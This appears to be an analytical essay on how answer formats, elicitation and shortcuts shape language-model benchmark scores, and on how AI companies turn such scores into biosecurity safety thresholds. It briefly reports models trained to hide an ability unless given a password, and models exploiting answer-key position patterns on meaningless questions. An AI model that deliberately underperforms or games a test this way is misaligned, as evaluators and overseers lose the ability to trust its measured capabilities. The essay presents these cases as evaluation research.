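HellaSwag scores changed the most. When answering by letter without an example, ten of the 22 models scored within a point of the 25% expected from guessing. A single example raised the average lettered score from 34% to 62%. Qwen3-8B rose from 26% to 82%, 11 points above its cloze score, and all six Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters did better by letter than by cloze. One example can show a model that a letter should follow the word "Completion:" at the end of the prompt, but it can't teach the model much about everyday events. So most of the 36-point gap came from models not recognizing that they should answer with a letter, and cloze scoring isn't the better format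 for every model on HellaSwag.

Something similar happened in the other direction on CommonsenseQA. The cloze prompt contained only the question, without even the word "Answer:", and adding one example raised the base version of Qwen3-8B's score from 31% to 71%.

That leaves large gaps on ARC-Challenge, MMLU and OpenBookQA. The choice of normalization probably explains part of them. When Gu and colleagues tested OpenBookQA, PMI normalization gave cloze scores about ten points higher than dividing by the number of tokens did. That is only a third of the OpenBookQA gap, and much of the rest is probably because the multiple-choice format lets the model see the other options.

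### Tying a letter to an option

To answer by letter, a model has to connect each letter with the content of its option. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) calls this skill multiple choice symbol binding. A model that has it chooses the same option even when reordering changes that option's letter. GPT-3 failed to do this when offered pizza, a lollipop and French beans as options A, B and C. It chose "A", the pizza, and chose "A" again after the pizza and the beans swapped places, although "A" was now the beans.

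Robinson and colleagues measure binding by showing a question with its options in every possible order (24 orders for four options). The score is the share of orders in which the model picks the option it chooses most often overall. A model that always says "A" gets 25%, because each option comes first in a quarter of the orders. A model that always picks the same option wherever it appears gets 100%, even if that option is wrong, so the measure doesn't depend on knowing the answer.

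On 100 OpenBookQA questions, the older GPT-2 scored close to 25%. GPT-3 did better, and Codex and the largest InstructGPT model did much better still. OpenAI had made Codex by training GPT-3 further on code, and InstructGPT by training it further to follow instructions.

GPT-3's and InstructGPT's scores on OpenBookQA are good evidence that the formats can measure different things. In the cloze format with the best normalization, GPT-3 scored 57.4% and InstructGPT 58.4%, so the two models seem to know about the same amount of science. When answering by letter, GPT-3 scored 41.4% and InstructGPT 77.4%. If InstructGPT's extra training had mainly taught it science, its cloze score should also have been well above GPT-3's.

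Robinson and colleagues then ran Codex on 20 datasets. Lettered scoring beat cloze scoring by 8.3 points on average with no worked examples, 12.2 with one, and 9.7 with as many as would fit in the prompt. They gave cloze scoring an advantage by using whichever normalization did best on each test set.

However, some of that lead came from defects in cloze scoring. When the researchers randomly changed the case of letters in the options, cloze accuracy fell by 12.4 points and lettered accuracy by only 1.3. The largest gap, 44 points, was on a reading test called Cosmos QA, and they attributed it to irregular spacing in the answer texts. The test was not meant to measure how well a model handles irregular spacing, so the view that score differences are procedural errors explains this gap better than the view that each format tests a different ability.

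Models that are poor at matching letters to answers often default to one letter. In *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024) asked five small open models to choose a letter without giving them a question, and all five preferred "A". They then made four versions of MMLU, in each of which one letter was never the right answer. The table shows results for three of the models, tested without worked examples.

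| Model | A never right (%) | B never right (%) | C never right (%) | D never right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.7 | 33.6 | 33.3 | 32.4 |
| Mistral | 27.3 | 44.5 | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3 | 56.0 | 58.6 | 57.1 | 62.9 |

GPT-2 answered "A" almost every time. Mistral's answers clearly reflected some knowledge of the material, but its score still varied by 24 points across the four versions of the test. Llama 3's score depended much less on the version. Moore and colleagues propose reporting the lowest of a model's four scores, so that a chance match between the answer key and the letter it picks most often can't raise its result.

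Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, used meaningless questions to expose a subtler weakness in newer models. Each question in their NonsenseQA test is a string of five to twenty random words, with four options of one to six random words each. The correct option is chosen at random, so no model should beat 25%.

Thirteen open models scored about 25% when answering by letter with the right answers in random positions. When the right answer was in the same position in the test question and all five worked examples, some models scored above 95%, and none averaged below 40%. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, referred to the answers in the examples in its written reasoning. Others seemed to follow the pattern without mentioning it.

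When Nowak and colleagues replaced the letters with dashes and had the models write out the chosen option in full, eight of the 13 averaged about 25%. Having the models write out the option made more difference than removing the letters did.

Spotting a pattern in an answer key is a real ability, but it is unrelated to the subject of a test. The experiment shows that a lettered score can reflect a model's skill at taking tests, even if the model binds letters to answers well. Ordinary benchmark scores may not be this inflated, because evaluators rarely put every right answer in the same place.

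### What the list of options gives away

Showing the options lets a model rule out wrong ones and check its own work. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports this checking in models' written reasoning. The models usually worked out an answer first, and if it wasn't on the list, they tried again or went through the options one at a time. A free-answer test would have given them no sign that their first answer was wrong.

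A model can even find the right answer from the options without seeing the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to do this. It reached 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 87% on HellaSwag. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with ten options per question, it reached 41%, where guessing gives 10%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote MMLU-Pro's additional wrong options, which may differ in style from the right ones.

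These figures show how much information the options carry, which may be more than an ordinary model uses. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that also sees the question may not need these clues.

Chandak and colleagues also point out that anyone who can judge whether a proposed answer is right can pick the right option from a list by judging each in turn. The reverse doesn't hold, because a person who picks from a list relies on knowing that one of the options is right, and may have no way to reject a wrong answer presented alone.

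They tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. A program can reliably check written answers to these problems, so its grades served as the reference. They then measured how well other scoring methods agreed with those grades, question by question, using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

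| Way of scoring | Agreement with the checked written answer (π) |
|---|---|
| A small second model compares the written answer with the reference answer | 0.97 |
| A large second model judges the written answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| The model judges each option separately and must get all of them right | 0.43 |
| The model picks from the list | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

Lucky guesses can't explain the low π for picking from the list. The model solved roughly half of the problems when it wrote its own answers. If it had picked the right option on all of those and guessed among four options on the rest, π would still have been about 0.75. In 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the right option but failed to write the right answer.

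The cloze-scoring figure is harder to interpret because cloze scoring doesn't let the model reason before answering. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the format with the effect of reasoning, and reasoning matters a great deal in competition mathematics.

In answer matching, the method in the first row, the second model doesn't have to solve the problem. To check the method on questions that no program can grade, two of the researchers marked written answers from four models on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Recent models used as graders agreed with the human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other.

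Chandak and colleagues then compared how 17 models ranked under lettered scoring and under answer matching. Two recent open models, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B, fell considerably in the MMLU-Pro rankings when they had to write their answers, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout in the GPQA-Diamond rankings. Several smaller commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, rose. The researchers find this plausible because companies train such models for conversation, where no one supplies options. Under answer matching, scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20%, and the best model got 60%.

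The changes in ranking are better evidence for separate abilities than the fall in scores. A free-answer test that was simply a harder test of the same ability would also lower every model's score, but the models' order would stay much the same.

However, these results cover only part of each benchmark. Chandak and colleagues removed the many multiple-choice questions that don't make sense without their options or have several good answers, which cut the dataset by more than half and left a larger share of science and mathematics. The removed questions may only be able to test recognition.

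### Whether the formats rank models alike

A sceptic can reply that people mostly use benchmarks to compare models. Measuring people's heights in inches instead of centimetres changes the numbers but not the order from shortest to tallest. If answer formats work the same way, models that are better at one of the abilities are also better at the others, and the distinction makes little practical difference.

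The MMLU results support the reply. In the per-model scores from Lee and colleagues, the rank correlation between lettered and cloze scoring is 0.77 without worked examples and 0.98 with five, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Once the prompt has made the task clear, the choice of format hardly changes how these 22 models rank on exam questions.

On HellaSwag, by contrast, the rank correlation between lettered and cloze scores is 0.29 without examples, though this is weak evidence because so many of the lettered scores are close to chance. With five examples, only one model is still at chance, but the correlation rises only to 0.45. Qwen3-4B then scores 78% by letter and 66% by cloze, while the base version of Mistral Nemo scores 50% and 82%. The two formats therefore rank these models in opposite orders, which a difference in units could not cause.

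Which format gives the best score can also vary from model to model. Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation*, put questions about irony, metaphor and other indirect language to four models. They compared five ways of getting an answer:

- The model wrote a free answer, and the researchers marked it.
- They compared the probabilities of the option texts.
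- They compared the probabilities of the option labels.
- The model rated each option on a five-point scale.
- They compared numerical representations of the prompt and each option.

Labels gave the best results for three of the four models. For GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, free answers did slightly better than any other method, and even the option texts beat the labels. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that psychologists know this problem from experiments with people, whose responses can also change qualitatively depending on how a question is asked. Their study is small, with 20 to 40 items for each type of language, and the models are old.

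Comparisons of multiple-choice and free-answer formats also give mixed results. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that six chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats. For questions about images, *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) found that agreement between the formats depended heavily on the dataset. Roughly 83% of model pairs ranked the same way in both formats on one dataset, but only about 55% did on another, close to the 50% expected by chance.

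The correlation between the two kinds of score also depends on the range of models compared. In *OmniVCBench* (2026), a test about cells, it was 0.94 across 11 models but only 0.21 among the four proprietary ones. Four models are too few to estimate the second correlation precisely, but a drop is expected because almost any test can separate weak models from strong ones. A high correlation across a wide range of models is therefore less reassuring for safety teams, who usually need to judge one new model that is close to the best existing ones.

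Average scores can also be similar across formats when individual results differ. In *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of listening to recordings, 19% of paired results were right only in multiple choice and 6% only in free answers. About another 39% earned partial marks as free answers, so they count in neither group. Showing the options usually helps, but it can mislead a model that can answer correctly without them. In one case, five models answered correctly without options, but four of them then chose a more dramatic wrong answer from the list.

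Safety cut-offs depend on the score itself, so the answer format would matter even if both formats ranked models identically. With five worked examples, Llama 3.1 8B gets 67% on MMLU by letter and 47% by cloze, so a 60% cut-off would flag it only in the letter format. Where the rankings agree as closely as they do on MMLU, evaluators could find an equivalent cut-off for each format by testing the same models in both. On HellaSwag, however, any such conversion would put some models on the wrong side of the cut-off.

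## The case for using the highest score any format gives

The third view of score differences is that a safety team should act on the higher score. Llama 3.1 8B gets 67% when scored by letter and 47% when scored by cloze, so a team with a 60% cut-off would treat the model as above it. On this view, a score reached under a reasonable procedure shows what the model can do, and the lower score shows only that the other procedure brought out less of what it knows.

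OLMES also reports the better of two formats, but it does so to compare weak and strong base models fairly. In safety work, the reason to use the highest score is that a dangerous-capability test is meant to measure the most a model can do. People who want to misuse a model can keep changing their prompts until something works, and they lose very little when an attempt fails.

### Why a low score is weak evidence

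A model that is able to answer a question can still be marked wrong for many reasons. It may write a sentence where the grading program expects a letter, misinterpret the prompt, or refuse to answer. A model that is unable to answer can do little but guess. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model has an ability, while a low score is weak evidence that it lacks one. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored close to chance on the letter-answer version of HellaSwag until the prompt included a worked example.

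The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. If evaluators miss a dangerous capability, a company may release the model without the safeguards it needs, and nobody can recall the copies once people have downloaded its weights. A false alarm leads to unnecessary safeguards, which cost money and may block legitimate questions from biologists.

Suppose a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, and let *p* be the probability that the model has the capability. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, treating the model as safe has an expected harm of 20*p*, and treating it as dangerous has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Treating it as dangerous does less expected harm whenever *p* is above 1/21, or about 5%. The ratio of 20 is invented, but any large ratio puts the cutoff at a low probability.

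These consequences alone justify a lower cut-off, but not any particular way of scoring. Lowering the cut-off to 45% would catch Llama 3.1 8B in either format, but it would miss a model that fails the format completely and scores 25%. Because 25% is chance level, a cut-off low enough to catch that model would flag every model, so the only useful way to catch it is to test it differently.

*The Elicitation Game* notes that people have often discovered new abilities in existing models, sometimes long after release. Its experiments use models that researchers trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. On multiple-choice questions, prompting techniques were enough to bring out the hidden ability.

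### What the guidance for evaluators recommends

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, prioritizes not underestimating capabilities that matter for risk. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

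Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accept a similar duty. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission in July 2025, commits them to using state-of-the-art techniques that minimise the risk of under-elicitation. Their evaluators must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. The companies also commit to providing enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that would make a model look weaker than it is.

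The same reasoning supports trying several answer formats. No single format gave the highest scores on every test Lee and colleagues ran, so an evaluator who used only one would have underestimated the models on some tests.

The newest guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) puts a limit on this practice. Evaluators may give each model the prompt and settings that suit it when they want to know what it is capable of, but they should judge every model's output by the same criteria.

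A scoring convention covers both how the model produces its answer and how that answer is judged. Adding worked examples or a clearer instruction changes how the model produces its answer, so evaluators can tailor these to each model. Choosing between per-token and PMI normalization for each model seems closer to changing how the answer is judged, because the model's probabilities for each option after the question stay the same and only the rule for ranking the options differs. Moving from lettered to cloze scoring changes both the prompt and the ranking rule, so the network's distinction doesn't settle that case.

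The top score also has to come from one format used on the whole test. If evaluators credited the model for every item it got right in at least one format, guessing would greatly raise its score. A model that guessed independently in three four-option formats would get about 58% of the items (1 − 0.75³) right at least once.

In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, an older account of the UK institute's work from 2024, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen wrote that they usually aimed to estimate the upper bound of a model's performance in the hands of highly skilled users. They tuned the procedure separately for each model, because some models benefited greatly from worked examples and others were sensitive to the setting that controls randomness. But they also pointed out a further limit to seeking the highest score, which is that anyone can get 100% by putting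 the correct answer in the prompt, without learning anything about the model.

Lettered scoring puts the correct answer in the prompt, along with three wrong ones. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen relied mainly on open-ended questions because real users ask them and a model can't answer them by ruling out wrong options. A safety team that keeps the highest score from lettered, cloze and free-answer tests will often end up with the lettered score, which measures whether the model can recognise an answer. That score is useful for ruling out danger, since a model that can't pick the right answer from a list usually can't write it either, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could help someone who has no list.

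### The best of several scores is partly luck

Statisticians have a different objection. Every test score depends partly on luck, because another sample of questions would have given a slightly different result. The standard error measures how much this luck typically shifts the score. For an accuracy of *p* on *n* independent items, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 3.5 percentage points for 50% accuracy on 200 items.

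Suppose that a model's true accuracy is 50% in each of four formats, and that the errors in the four scores are independent and normally distributed. The highest score is then highest only by chance, and on average it lies about 1.03 standard errors above the true accuracy. An evaluator who keeps that score would, on average, report about 53.6% on the 200-item test.

The figure of 1.03 comes from a standard formula. If φ is the density of the normal distribution and Φ is the probability of a value below a given point, the expected maximum of *k* scores, in standard errors, is

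*k* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*k* − 1) d*x*

Any of the *k* scores could be the highest. For each possible value *x*, the formula multiplies the density of one score at *x* by the probability that all the others are lower. The bias grows with the number of formats or prompts that the evaluator tries:

| Scores to choose from | Average excess (standard errors) | Excess on 200 items (points) | Excess on 1,273 items (points) |
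|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.9 | 3.5 |

A few percentage points can matter near a cut-off. If the cut-off on the 200-item test is 53%, a model with a true accuracy of 50% has about a 20% chance of scoring above the cut-off in one format. If it is tested in four formats and the scores are independent, the chance that at least one is above the cut-off is about 59%.

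The bias is usually smaller than it would be if the scores were independent, because evaluators normally use the same questions in every format. A lucky sample of easy questions raises all the scores together, so only the remaining differences between formats can make one score highest by chance. If every pair of scores has a correlation of *r*, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − *r*), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. The bias also nearly disappears when one format is much better than the others, because that format scores highest regardless of luck. For example, a gap of 20 points on the 14,000 questions of MMLU is too large to be due to luck.

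The bias in the top score makes a poor safety margin, even though it errs on the side of caution. Its size depends on how many formats a team tried and how many questions the test had, and neither has anything to do with how dangerous the model is.

The bias can also make a new model look safer than an older one. Under the EU code, a company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" partly because its benchmark scores are no higher than the older model's. If the company tried 20 prompts on the older model and two on the new one, luck would raise the older model's score more. Under the European Commission text, companies are supposed to allow a sufficiently wide margin for measurement error in these comparisons, but giving both models the same number of attempts would remove this source of error with little extra effort.

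The better reply is to hold some items back. The evaluator randomly splits the items into a tuning set and a held-out set, tries every format on the tuning set, and picks the one that scores highest. The evaluator then runs only that format on the held-out set and reports the score. The chosen format may have been lucky on the tuning items, but that luck doesn't carry over to items that played no part in the choice. Its expected score on the held-out items is therefore its true accuracy.

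In the example with four equally good formats, the winning format scores about 54% or more on the tuning items and 50% on average on the held-out ones. If the formats differ, the evaluator will sometimes pick one that isn't quite the best, so the reported score will on average slightly understate the best format's true accuracy. Understating a capability is the dangerous direction of error, but the error is small when the tuning set is large, because formats that are still easy to confuse must have similar accuracies.

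The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation is failing to use separate items for exploring, tuning and the final result. As a starting point, it suggests setting aside two to five items for exploring by hand, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. It adds that the number of items in a set usually matters more than the percentage.

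But holding back a quarter of a 1,273-item test leaves only 318 items for the final score, which doubles its standard error from 1.4 points to 2.8. That is a large loss of precision for removing a bias of at most about 1.4 points from choosing among four formats. The evaluator can avoid most of this loss by splitting the items into halves, choosing a format on each half, scoring it on the other half and averaging the two results. Every item then counts towards the final score under a format chosen without it.

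### High scores without the knowledge

Holding items back doesn't help if a model can answer correctly without the knowledge the test is supposed to measure, because the same shortcut works just as well on new items from that test. Such shortcuts also undermine the assumption that models which lack an ability have few ways to score well.

WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, is a good case for studying this. Its 1,273 four-option questions cover biology that is related to biological threats but not harmful in itself. Developers use WMDP in safety reports. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, gives scores on the WMDP chemistry questions.

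*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studied whether developers can keep a model ignorant of dangerous topics by removing documents about them from its training data. It also found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, even though this requires no understanding of the questions.

They then gave three open models the answer options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B got 54.7% right, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3's score is unlikely to come from memorised answers, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023 and the benchmark came out in March 2024.

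All three models got the same 405 items right, or 32% of the test. If their successes had been unrelated, they would have agreed on only about 180, so some items clearly give away more than others. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 items and called the other 868 the robust set. They also trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on unfiltered data and others on filtered data. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist keywords. For the last phase of training, the weak filter let a small classifier approve some of those documents. This is how the models scored when they saw the full questions:

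| Training data | All 1,273 items (%) | The 405 items (%) | The other 868 items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |

(The figures for the strong filter don't quite fit together. The two subsets imply an overall score of 39.3%, so one of the three numbers probably contains a small error.)

Removing the 405 items lowers the unfiltered model's score by almost ten points. A safety team that took that model's highest score would use 52.8%, which is slightly lower than what Llama 3.3 got without reading the questions. Both filtered models did see the questions, yet they score lower on the full test than a rule of always picking the longest option. A cut-off of 45% would pass both models and flag the longest-option rule, which requires no knowledge of biology.

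O'Brien and colleagues see the gap between the two sets of items as confirmation that the benchmark contains many exploitable patterns, and the longest-option result supports them. But the table also contains evidence that the 405 items test knowledge. The strong filter lowered the score by 24 points on these items and by less than 9 on the others. If models answered the 405 items purely from patterns such as length, removing biology from the training data should have made little difference to their scores on those items.

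A more likely explanation is that options often contain complete statements, and a model that knows some biology can tell which one is true. Removing such items removes both shallow shortcuts and easy knowledge. The drop from 52.8% to 43.2% is therefore a poor estimate of how much the model gained from shortcuts, since the score fell partly because the remaining items are harder.

Research on other benchmarks supports this. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer options from three benchmarks, without the questions. All of the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 56% on ARC. The researchers also classified 180 written reasoning traces from three of the models on ARC. Some traces relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models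 recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones or tried to infer the question.

When the models tried to infer the missing question from the four answer options and then answered correctly, their guess matched the real question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When they answered wrongly, it matched 9% and 13% of the time. Balepur and colleagues can't rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training, although no guess repeated a question word for word, and they treat the reasoning traces only as soft evidence of how the models reached their answers. Even so, inferring a question from its options and then answering it takes a good deal of knowledge.

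*BenchMarker* (2026) applies this distinction to individual items. If the options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine, a model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut, or because it infers that the question is about recycling. The tool prompts language models to answer from the options alone and to guess the question. It flags the item only if they answer correctly and their guess doesn't match the real question. Removing only flagged items would discard fewer useful ones than removing every item that models can answer from the options alone. However, a model that recognises a true statement without guessing the question would still trigger the flag.

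Test writers can also repair a faulty item. Balepur and colleagues describe a question about the best way to demonstrate an exothermic reaction, with a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as options. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly without seeing the question by picking the engine, the only option that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer answered correctly from the options alone.

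Evaluators can answer the shortcut objection by fixing the test and keeping the rule. They can run a second version that shows only the answer options, and treat a high score on the normal version with suspicion if the two scores are close. Balepur and colleagues found close scores on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. When GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R answered immediately, they did almost as well without the questions as with them. Letting the models reason first widened the gap noticeably, so in this case better elicitation also made the score more informative.

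Shortcuts can only help a model, so even before a test is repaired, a low score in the model's best format is reassuring if the evaluators have tried hard enough. If that score is high, evaluators need a second test on which the shortcuts don't work.

### One comparison, two winners

Cloze scoring offers such a test because it hides the options, so the model can't compare them. To build a cloze version of WMDP-Bio, O'Brien and colleagues first used OpenAI's o3 model to find questions that don't work without their options, such as those that have "all of the above" as an answer or ask which of the following is the most likely. They removed 197 of the 1,273 questions, which left 1,076.

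The options of the remaining items were ranked by length-normalized log-probability. Dividing by length can favour long options, which are often correct on this benchmark, but it can't have helped the filtered models much, because they scored no better than chance.

They used the robust lettered set and the cloze set to compare filtering with circuit-breaking, a safeguard that developers add after training. Circuit-breaking changes a model's internal activity when the model processes text on an unwanted topic, so that it can no longer make normal use of what it knows. It is meant to leave the model's handling of other text unchanged. A filtered model, by contrast, should never have learned the material.

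The format determined which safeguard looked better. The models with circuit-breaking showed less of the unwanted knowledge than the filtered models under lettered scoring, but more under cloze scoring. O'Brien and colleagues describe both advantages as slight and the two methods as comparable overall, a conclusion they could reach only because they ran both formats. A developer who had run only one would have had a reason to prefer whichever safeguard looked better under it.

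One possible explanation is that a lettered prompt contains four options full of specialist biology, and circuit-breaking disrupts the model's processing of such text. A filtered model can still read the options and compare them using general science and test-taking skill, but cloze scoring removes that help.

The format matters even more when the question is whether the filtered models know anything about the topic at all. A developer using the cloze scores could report that the models have no measurable knowledge of it. But the models scored 34–35% on the 868 robust lettered items, about six standard errors above chance. A developer following the top-score rule would have to use that figure and couldn't make that claim.

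The extra nine or ten points may still not reflect dangerous knowledge. The robust set excludes only items that all three test models answered correctly from the options alone, so it still includes items that one or two of them answered that way. The published percentages imply that Llama 3.3 70B got about 34% of the robust items right without seeing the questions, which is close to what the filtered models scored when they saw them. This shows that the options in the robust set still contain clues to the answers. It doesn't prove that the filtered models relied on test-taking skill, because Llama 3.3 is ten times as large and may have used its knowledge of biology.

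O'Brien and colleagues also considered the opposite error, that filtering might have removed exam-style text and left the models less practised at answering by letter. They further trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training data, after removing any that contained terms from their keyword list. Both models gained about two points on the robust set, and the gap between them remained. They concluded that the filtered model's lower score was most likely due to a real lack of knowledge.

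Some of the reversal between formats could come from the choice of questions, because the lettered and cloze sets contain different items as well as different prompts. At least 671 items must belong to both sets, and running both formats on only those items would be an easy way to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the questions.

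## The case that safety thresholds rest on judgement, not on a score

O'Brien and colleagues weighed the results from both answer formats together to judge which safeguard was better. The fourth view of score differences is that AI companies make safety decisions in much the same way. They describe capability thresholds in words, collect several kinds of evidence, and have people judge whether a model fits the description. If so, a new scoring convention for one test would change one piece of evidence, which the decision-makers already know is rough.

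If this view is right, scoring conventions matter for the quality of the science but will rarely change whether a company applies stronger safeguards.

### Thresholds written in words

In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, for vetted users. The lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, concerns weapons that already exist. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

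That definition contains no percentage. Anthropic writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes. It treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities because the model is generally more capable than earlier models that Anthropic had "conservatively treated" the same way. If a different test format had lowered the model's virology scores by 20 points, the model would still have been more capable overall than its predecessors, and the argument for caution would have been much the same.

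The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if it can stand in for the few experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic didn't settle this one by precaution, and it drew on several kinds of evidence:

- Expert red teaming, in which specialists in fields such as virology and chemical defence probed the model for dangerous help and rated how useful it was.
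- A trial with people, in which five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists'.
- Automated tests, including two on predicting or designing the behaviour of biological sequences.

Mythos 5.1 passed a mark for "notable" capability on each of those two automated tests, but Anthropic still concluded that it does not cross CB-2. The reviewers had found that the model rarely produced new ideas, went along with whatever framing a user gave it, and presented guesses as firm figures. Anthropic calls the automated tests necessary but not sufficient for a decision about models of this class. Its conclusion despite the high scores is good evidence for the fourth view.

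Anthropic relies even less on test scores for its threshold on automating AI research. Recent models have beaten the best human results on many of its automated tests, and Anthropic didn't run those tests on Mythos 5.1. The biggest factor in its assessment was its staff's experience of using the model for daily research, in which the model did not seem close to replacing senior researchers.

OpenAI also describes its thresholds in words. Its *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends which safeguards to use. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, as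 quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch. "Counterfactual" means compared with what they could have done without the model, using the tools available in 2021.

OpenAI has acted on unclear evidence too. When it launched ChatGPT agent in 2025, OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry without "definitive evidence" that it could help a novice do severe harm. More recently, OpenAI announced, based on test results and expert assessments, that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in cybersecurity. It had rated earlier models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in that area. A company that has to rule out a danger, rather than prove it, can act before a score reaches any particular level.

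Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It runs early-warning tests whose results feed into "holistic assessments" that end with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, adds Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the addition but objects that the company still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. The reviewer and the defender of the fourth view agree on how the decision is made but disagree on whether that is reassuring.

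### Judgement has scoring problems too

Anthropic's experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, a 3 on this scale, and a third gave it a 0. The average is 2, which none of them gave. This disagreement is at least as much reason for distrust as a 20-point gap between two answer formats on a test.

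Thresholds defined in words are also imprecise. The AI Lab Watch post objects that OpenAI's biology threshold could mean helping 0.01% or 100% of novices. Changing the answer format can't push a model over a threshold that vague, but the vagueness also prevents outsiders from checking whether the company has classified the model correctly.

When a company does try to remove the vagueness, it ends up with a scoring rule. At Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, set a numerical rule for "material uplift", the extra help a model gives beyond public tools. In their trial, 527 non-experts wrote plans with or without a model, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which were which. For a model to count as giving material uplift in a domain, at least one grade has to meet two conditions:

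- The model raises the average by at least 10% of the scale, which is one point on a scale from 0 to 10.
- The difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for the number of comparisons.

Both conditions must hold for people who used the model from the start and for people who used it to revise an earlier plan. Only the radiological domain met the rule. Based partly on this numerical result, Amazon changed the model's training and its content filters, and a retest found that the model no longer exceeded the limits.

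The result depends on details that look minor, such as the number of comparisons and the choice of measure. The correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons, so with 20 comparisons, each difference would have to be one that chance produces less than 0.25% of the time. Adding items to the grading form would therefore make each item harder to pass. Gupta and colleagues also checked whether specialists rated at least 10% of the samples as expert-level instruction. All four domains passed on that measure, with shares from 19% to 69%.

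### Scores decide which evidence exists

Companies that rely on judgement still set numerical thresholds. Anthropic publishes the scores it treats as marking notable capability. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance but keeps them internal, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out. Google DeepMind has attached alert thresholds to its early-warning tests. None of these numbers settles a decision by itself, and Anthropic's treatment of CB-2 shows that a company can set them aside.

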